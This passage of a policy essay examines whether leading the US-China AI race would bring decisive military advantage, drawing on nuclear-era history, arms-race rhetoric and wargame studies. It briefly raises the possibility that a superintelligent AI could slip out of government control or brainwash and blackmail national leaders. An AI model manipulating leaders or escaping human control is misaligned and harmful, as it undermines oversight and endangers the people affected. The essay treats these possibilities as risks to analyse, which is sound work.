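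Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces and make its own AI industry more resilient, instead of concentrating on winning the race. A country that is behind could do the same. A government has less to fear from coming second if it is confident that it could survive a period of inferiority.

### Powers that nobody can specify

Some arguments for the military premise rest on the possibility that a superintelligence might invent something no human strategist has thought of, rather than on any particular weapon. Fearon compares this kind of debate to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI can have any power that physics allows, no defence is good enough. Racing would also make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with such powers.

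Fearon proposes some limits on what AI could do in war. If a general secretly chooses between plans by tossing a coin, an AI cannot know the result in advance. It also cannot predict exactly how a war will unfold, because the outcome depends on too many details that nobody can observe. He cites Edward Geist of RAND, who thinks that combining all the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

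Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can define it constructively. They argue that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

This is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence will survive, but it is not evidence that deterrence will fail. It is also a problem for anyone who wants a state to win the race, because the more an AI's abilities exceed human understanding, the less reason there is to expect a government to control it. Rendall and colleagues think the real question is whether humans would still be in charge. The military premise may be most plausible for an AI of this kind, but such an AI would also make it hardest to believe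 the fourth premise, that the government keeps control of its advantage.

They also question how Aschenbrenner expects the United States to get from building superintelligence to enforcing safety rules on the world. He seems to assume that China would not start a war to prevent this, and that the United States could then either intimidate the Chinese government or disarm and overthrow it at an acceptable cost. Either would be difficult if China could still retaliate.

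In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees a great deal of hype about how AI will transform deterrence, especially among people who work in AI. Winter-Levy thinks that AI experts do not understand nuclear strategy and that nuclear experts do not always keep up with AI.

### Smaller military gains

A lead in AI could still be valuable in wars that do not threaten a nuclear power's survival. Fearon expects AGI to improve the targeting of conventional weapons and make it easier to break into an enemy's military networks. He compares this to Azerbaijan's early use of drones, which helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. If China got the new capabilities first, it might use them to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would have much more to fear, which could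 give it a reason to seek one or the other.

Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders once more than one state had it, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting would expose them. If both sides could break into each other's networks, neither could be sure its own systems would work, and both might be more reluctant to start a war. But if only one side could, it might have a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while.

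The same uncertainty could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without realising that its rival had already compromised its systems. AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could disagree about which was stronger and both expect to win.

### Four years alone with the bomb

Some writers expect the winner's advantage to last almost indefinitely. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the winner's period of monopoly as "near infinity" and the effect on the loser as fatal. The closest historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends that people thinking about AI learn from Cold War debates, but with discernment.

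For most of those four years, the United States had very few bombs. According to declassified figures, it had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The bombs were stored in pieces, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948, only about 30 American aircraft could drop them.

American leaders hoped the bomb would give them influence even if they did not use it. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected it to make the Soviet Union more cooperative at a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. But his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb, and the meeting ended without agreement. In 1946, the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, since it would have had to accept inspections and give up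 its own project while America still had the bomb.

When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until May 1949, and the Western allies supplied the city by air. The American monopoly on atomic weapons may have discouraged the Soviet Union from shooting down the supply planes or going to war, but it did not make the Soviets give in.

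One reason was that the United States could not have been sure of winning quickly. In May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a surrender. Western planners also thought the Soviet army could retaliate without nuclear weapons by overrunning much of Western Europe.

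Political and moral restraint also mattered. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. But as Winter-Levy explains, American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, years before most American intelligence analysts expected it. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the Soviet design was close to it. The American stockpile did not pass 800 bombs until 1952, three years after the Soviet test ended the American monopoly.

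The American lead in atomic weapons in the 1940s lasted long enough for a decisive strategic advantage, but the arsenal was too small during that time to provide one. A leader in AI could copy its software in hours, but it would still need enough sensors, interceptors or drones. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's army without killing anyone would face fewer moral objections than an atomic attack on 70 cities, so American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence of how a government would use superintelligence.

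### A battleship and a fighter jet

HMS *Dreadnought* entered service with the British navy in December 1906. It had ten heavy guns, when most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every older battleship obsolete, and because Britain had more of those than anyone else, it also wiped out much of Britain's lead.

The United States and Japan had already designed similar ships, and Germany had its first in service by October 1909, less than three years after Britain. Britain still led in 1914, with about 29 of the new ships to Germany's 17, mainly because it had more shipyards and spent more on its navy. An AI breakthrough could also make existing weapons obsolete. If cheap autonomous weapons did this to aircraft carriers, the United States would lose more than China, because it has more carriers.

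Copying may have become harder since then. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compare how Germany quickly matched the *Dreadnought* despite British efforts at secrecy with how China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter even with cyber espionage and global trade. They argue that modern weapons are so complex that stolen designs are no longer enough. Manufacturers also need engineering experience built up over many years, which is hard to steal.

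This is evidence that a leader in military technology can keep its lead for longer than Britain did. But the complexity that slows the follower also slows the leader. The F-22 took more than twenty years to go from the air force's first requirements to active service. If AI-enabled weapons took nearly that long to develop, a lead of a few months or years in AI would not produce many of them.

AI models are also easier to steal than fighter jets in that a copied model works exactly like the original, provided the thief has the chips to run it. The thief would still have to build weapons around it, and Gilli and Gilli's argument would apply to those. But if the AI could do the work of experienced engineers, it would help both the thief and the original owner build weapons faster, and it is hard to say which would gain more.

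### What would set AI apart

The speed of weapons programmes would be good evidence of whether a lead in AI would bring military dominance. If AI helped a state develop and deploy something as complicated as the F-22 in one year instead of twenty, a short lead would be much more dangerous than in the past. Many finished designs would not be enough, since most of the delays Fearon describes come after the design stage.

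A navy could also test how well AI detects submarines by using it to search for its own. If the AI reliably found submarines whose crews were trying their hardest to hide, deterrence would look much weaker. But the navy would not learn what countermeasures a rival had prepared, and it would almost certainly keep the results secret.

Outsiders could watch for changes in nuclear forces. A state that stopped relying on submarines, built many more warheads or gave junior officers the authority to launch them would probably be worried about losing its second strike. But its fear might be mistaken, or it might have other reasons for expanding its arsenal.

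How long followers take to catch up also matters. If a state stole a rival's best model and still could not build comparable weapons several years later, Gilli and Gilli's argument would apply to AI, and the leader's advantage could last. If the state had similar weapons within a year or two, AI would be more like the *Dreadnought*, which rivals soon matched.

The most direct evidence that a lead in AI brings military dominance would be a nuclear-armed state giving up something vital, such as territory or its choice of government, because a rival had better AI. North Korea has not done so, despite being far weaker than the United States in almost every other respect. If a state did give in, other governments would have to ask whether it had lost its ability to retaliate or only believed that it had.

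## How national security language spreads the belief

A government might give in to a rival with better AI if it wrongly believed that it could no longer retaliate. A government might also race to build advanced AI because it wrongly believed that the winner takes everything. Politicians, officials and company heads have made this winner-take-all claim, or something close to it, since at least 2017, mostly when talking about national security.

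### From a talk to students to a summit

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly on the technology, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead, as it did with nuclear technology. People who quote him usually leave out the second part.

American fears of losing an AI race to China began in the same year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based largely on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, three ideas became popular among American policymakers: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The third idea was part of the Biden administration's reason for trying to keep advanced chips out of China.

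In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended racing to AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. The comparison is awkward because the United States began the original project out of fear of a German atomic bomb, and Germany never came close to building one.

Two months later, Amodei (2025) wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the incoming Trump administration had a chance to establish a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. In July 2025, the White House opened *Winning the Race* by declaring that the country was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. *Winning the Race* predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This prediction concerns the size of an industry rather than who reaches AGI first.

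By September 2026, Amodei wanted companies to slow down, but he still thought a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that it would put China in a position to "militarily dominate democracies". Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*, citing Reuters). Later that month he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and said it would not allow any "globalist regulation". He also said that the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

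| When | Who | What the race is for | What the winner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Putin | Leadership in AI | Rule over the world |
| November 2024 | US-China commission | AGI | AGI before China |
| July 2025 | White House | The largest AI ecosystem | Control of standards, economic and military benefits |
| September 2026 | Amodei | A lead over China | Safety from Chinese military domination |
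| September 2026 | Trump | "AI" | Victory |
| November 2026 | Trump | Leadership in "superintelligence" | Prosperity and growth |

Only Putin and Trump, in his September remark, came close to saying that the winner gets everything, and neither explained how that would happen. The others claimed less, but someone who hears them all can easily combine what the commission said about AGI, the White House about dominance and Amodei about drones into a single winner-take-all belief. Aschenbrenner is one of the few people who have argued for that belief at length.

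### What Chinese leaders say

China has its own ambition to lead in AI, and its leaders have used competitive language too. In 2017, the State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and its opening lines called for a "first-mover advantage". In 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should take the commanding heights in core AI technologies. *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, an article from Vietnam's national radio broadcaster, VOV, points out that the Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper described a trend towards "intelligentised" warfare.

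A first-mover advantage can be small or brief, though. Chinese plans also mostly treat AI as a technology to spread through the economy. Transformer notes that the government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a single breakthrough.

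The Chinese government's actions are better evidence of its intentions than its public strategy, which would not mention a secret project. It has not brought the country's computing power together, as a large state project to build AGI would probably require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want AGI, but their companies have much less money for it than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This funding gap is weaker evidence of China's intentions, because export controls limit how many advanced chips its companies can buy.

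In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. These proposals also suit China, which is behind in frontier AI and would gain influence if developing countries used its open models.

Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, was blunter. He told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). He suggested that China's control of rare earths could stop the United States from turning its AI advances into military power. Gao was not announcing government policy, but his remark and Xi's both present China as wanting to prevent an American monopoly more than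 to win its own.

In game-theoretic terms, that is fear without greed, which would make restraint possible if each side trusted the other. But American leaders describe their motives the same way, and a government that did want to dominate would have good reason to say it was only defending itself.

### A race without a finish line

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a country would have to lead in. America might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. If China could break into American weapons systems and the United States could not stop it, China would have a serious advantage wherever it ranked overall.

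American officials still talk about winning the AI race, but they have changed what they mean by it. Under Biden, the aim was to reach AGI before China, which meant restricting chip exports. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser, said the race was won when "the world runs on the American technology stack". On that view, selling chips to China can help the United States win. Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia both appeal to American leadership, but Anthropic wants tighter export controls and Nvidia calls them misguided. Because the goal of winning can be used to justify either restricting or allowing chip sales, it gives a government little guidance on policy, but it still adds pressure to move quickly.

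Trump's order on terminology made it less clear what would count as winning the race. The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in American law. Under that definition, the United States can lead the world in superintelligence even if no one has built an AI that greatly exceeds human ability. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the White House has even used the term for America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services.

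The winner-take-all belief is most plausible for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Once officials use that word for every AI system, people may start to apply the belief to ordinary products. Trump's stated reason for the change, however, was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Hindustan Times describes the order as an attempt to improve AI's image at a time when 71 per cent of Americans in one poll wanted stricter guardrails. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. A definition that required superhuman ability would restore the distinction between superintelligence and ordinary AI.

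### How a possibility becomes a plan

Governments have good reason to prepare for unlikely dangers, and even a small chance of a decisive advantage can create a prisoner's dilemma. But other people may wrongly take these preparations as a sign that governments think the dangers are likely.

Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance that the first country to reach AGI will dominate, and they start a large programme just in case. Chinese officials see the spending and conclude that the Americans think the chance is much higher, perhaps because they know something China does not. China starts its own programme, and the Americans take this as confirmation and raise their estimate to 20 per cent, even though neither side has learned anything about what AGI can do.

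Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could itself be harmful, because it could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They also accepted that the language reflected real changes, including China's goal of global leadership. Transformer reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh later called the race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

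His phrase covers two claims, one about a race and one about dominance. A story about a race can start one, because a race consists of what people do. Whether the winner would gain dominance depends instead on whether the technology can defeat a rival's defences. Two governments could therefore persuade each other to race for dominance that the technology cannot provide.

### Who gains from saying it

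Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done if they "attach the word China" to it. Companies have often invoked China when seeking public money or opposing regulation. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

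Others have sold weapons or investments. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War". His company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

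Officials can also gain from national security language, since it can help them justify larger budgets. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, although some of that increase may be because AI became much more useful in those years.

Calls for caution can be just as self-interested. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A slowdown that kept the companies in the same order would benefit the leader. Transformer, a critic of the race, discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET and RAND, which seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

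A company that wants contracts or fewer rules has a reason to keep saying that second place in the AI race would be a disaster, and hardly anyone earns money by arguing that it might be tolerable. These interests affect how often people hear the claim, but they don't make it false, and many of the people who repeat it probably believe it.

### Each side quotes the other

American companies and officials began to warn of a race after China published its 2017 AI plan. When the White House published its own plan in July 2025, Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the White House plan's first line, about global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

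Something similar happened to Amodei's essay, which proposed slowing down and eventually coordinating with China, but also keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called this an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". An American who read only that reply might conclude that China would never cooperate, and a Chinese reader who saw only Amodei's remarks about China might conclude the same about the United States.

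Hawks in each country therefore find their most useful quotations in what the other country's hawks say. Advocates of cooperation have a harder time, because opponents at home can accuse them of helping the rival. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, a lobbyist whose group receives money from Meta said he was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Hostile quotations can do harm even if only one side takes them seriously, because a government that believes the race is winner-take-all can draw a sceptical one into it.

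In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made members of the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. Falcucci acknowledges that political leaders may react differently.

Political leaders have also cooperated despite their competitive language. In the same month that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

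### Why no lead feels large enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States could slow down more comfortably if it were further ahead of China. She asked how far ahead it would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. American policy seems to her to be based on the idea that a bigger lead is always better.

She describes a "but China" bundle of arguments that people use whenever someone proposes slowing down. If Chinese models are behind, someone will say that China will soon catch up because it has more electricity, engineers or data, or that China is better at putting AI to use, so America must not lose its one advantage. The bundle can be persuasive even if each argument is wrong, because a person who gives up one can move on to the next.

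China's surveillance and large population give it less of an advantage in training AI than many people think. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share their data with one another. Raw data also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that the initial stage of training, which uses the most raw data, accounted for 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and will account for about 7 per cent by late 2026. Qian thinks people often mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities, and a few striking examples for the norm.

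News makes the problem worse. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said it proved Trump was right to cancel Biden's AI rules. Amodei wrote that the release made export controls "even more existentially important". Yet he told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had considered DeepSeek China's most capable developer for over a year.

Good news can lead to the same conclusion. By this reasoning, the United States must hurry if China catches up, and if China falls behind, US policies are working and the country must not waste its lead. A government that reasons this way will never see any result as a reason to slow down. It could avoid this by deciding in advance how large a lead would be enough and how to measure it. Qian doubts that measurements alone would settle the question, because the fear of losing leads people to look for evidence that they are losing.

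### The missile gap

A similar fear from the Cold War can be compared with the facts. VOV likens the AI race to the "missile gap", the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles.

The fear grew after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. That December, American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles by mid-1959. In August 1958, they judged that it had the technical and industrial capacity for 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won the presidency.

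In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the analysts reduced their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational missiles, and the United States was ahead.

The effect on American spending is harder to judge. Total defence spending rose from about $45 billion in 1957 to about $50 billion in 1961, only slightly faster than prices. President Eisenhower, who had seen photographs from spy planes, doubted there was a gap and resisted calls for a much larger build-up. Kennedy built up American forces more quickly and continued after the gap turned out to be imaginary. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

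In a 1967 speech, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained why the United States had built a large missile force. He said the Soviet Union had very few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, so the United States insured itself against that possibility. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed so many missiles. He added that each side's build-up provokes the other's.

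McNamara's account is strong evidence that a government can base its own plans on what a rival is able to do, since he was describing decisions he had helped to make. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of campaign slogans. Soviet secrecy, Sputnik and the 1961 Berlin crisis could all have led to a similar build-up even if nobody had spoken of a gap. Eisenhower also showed that a leader with good information can resist popular fear.

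The comparison with AI is imperfect too. Satellite counts of missile launchers settled the earlier argument. Researchers already publish frequent measurements of the gap in AI, most of which show China months behind, but people still argue that China is about to win. They have some reason to, because tests of released models cannot rule out a secret project or a sudden breakthrough.

### Forty-three simulated races

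*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. An expert in gathering judgements questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

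The facilitators remembered that races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and that the losing bloc then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players struggled to cooperate and often used deception, even after agreeing to slow down. Players representing companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in private.

In the game, however, several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Players could therefore go to war to avoid losing everything, even though the game often had more than one winner.

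We cannot tell from the games whether language caused this behaviour. The rules already set up something like a race, and no group played the same game with a different description. Researchers could test this by telling half the groups that they had to win a race and the other half that they were developing a shared technology, while keeping everything else the same. The evidence also comes from the recollections of three people who run a game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and players in an afternoon's exercise do not face the real consequences of going to war.

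Running the games made the facilitators more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China coming first if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They now think agreements that let both democratic and non-democratic governments survive are critical. Such an agreement would make losing less terrible, so players would have less reason to fight over who came first.

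### If the rivalry is real

Many people who call AI development a race would reply that they are only describing what they see. The United States and China do have conflicting interests, both militaries are adopting AI, and China announced its ambitions before most American politicians began talking about a race. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, says both countries see AI as one of the most important areas of strategic competition, if not the most important. But he adds in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that leaders have to weigh AI against everything else, from the war in Iran to rare earths.

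This reply is largely right about the rivalry, which politicians could not end by choosing friendlier words. If China is developing military AI, an American government that refused to say so would leave its public badly informed. But two countries can compete fiercely over a technology that both will have, as they do over ships and aircraft. The evidence that China wants better AI does not show that it is trying to reach AGI first, and even a deliberate Chinese race to AGI would not show that the winner could dominate.

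A speaker can describe the rivalry accurately without adding that only one country can win. People can check the claim "China is developing AI-guided drones, and we need defences against them", and it suggests a specific response, whereas "Whoever wins AI wins" is almost impossible to check and suggests only going faster.

### Using a lead to buy time

The best argument for staying ahead is that whoever is ahead has time to be careful. Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, argues that the United States should build a lead over China and use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*.

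In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he adds that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

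A country that slows down for safety work can gain at most the length of its lead before a rival moving at full speed catches up. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and slows to half speed, while China continues as before. After 14 months, American companies have made seven months of progress and gained seven months for safety work, but China has caught up. Slowing down more gently would spread those seven months over a longer period without adding to them. The current lead is too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants, so China would have to slow down too or the lead would have to grow.

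Extending a lead by racing postpones the time for safety work without adding to it. If the United States races at one and a half times its normal speed for a year, its lead grows from seven months to 13. It can then slow down by 13 months, but racing has also brought advanced AI six months closer, so it still gains only seven months overall. Having that time later could be worthwhile if Amodei is right that researchers learn more from more advanced models, but the extra speed also adds risk.

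Slowing the rival does create more time. If export controls delayed China by six months without speeding up American companies, the United States could slow down by 13 months and gain all 13. Tarun Chhabra, another former Biden official, argued for such controls when he testified to a Senate committee for Anthropic. He said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

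China might also slow down without an agreement, because it depends on following American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice its present lag, if it could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies made fewer new discoveries for China to copy, Chinese progress would probably slow too. If the United States fell to half its normal speed and China to three-quarters, China would need 28 months to close a seven-month gap, and the United States would gain 14 months for safety.

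*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing computing power. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If China came close to catching up, the United States could use that advantage to do research faster or run more AI workers. Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong. For example, China might pool its computing power when American companies could not, or export controls might fail.

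These arguments make a slowdown look less risky than much of the talk about a race does, even for people who want America to stay ahead. But they depend on the leader using its lead for safety. Anthropic says that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", and Amodei wants their lead to be as large as possible. But unless there is an agreed size of lead at which the leader slows down, it will always have a reason to wait for a larger one.

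Bauschard cites a 2025 report warning that if China thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became lasting. An American official may see a larger lead as time for safety work, while a Chinese official may see it as a sign that little time is left to act. A promise to use the lead for safety work would not reassure China much if the same speech called for global dominance.

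In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when enmity between the rivals is 0.4, the leader can raise its safety from 0.5 to 1 by doubling its lead from 0.2 to 0.4. But if the campaign to build that lead convinces both sides that losing would be twice as bad as they had thought, enmity rises to 0.8 and safety stays at 0.5.
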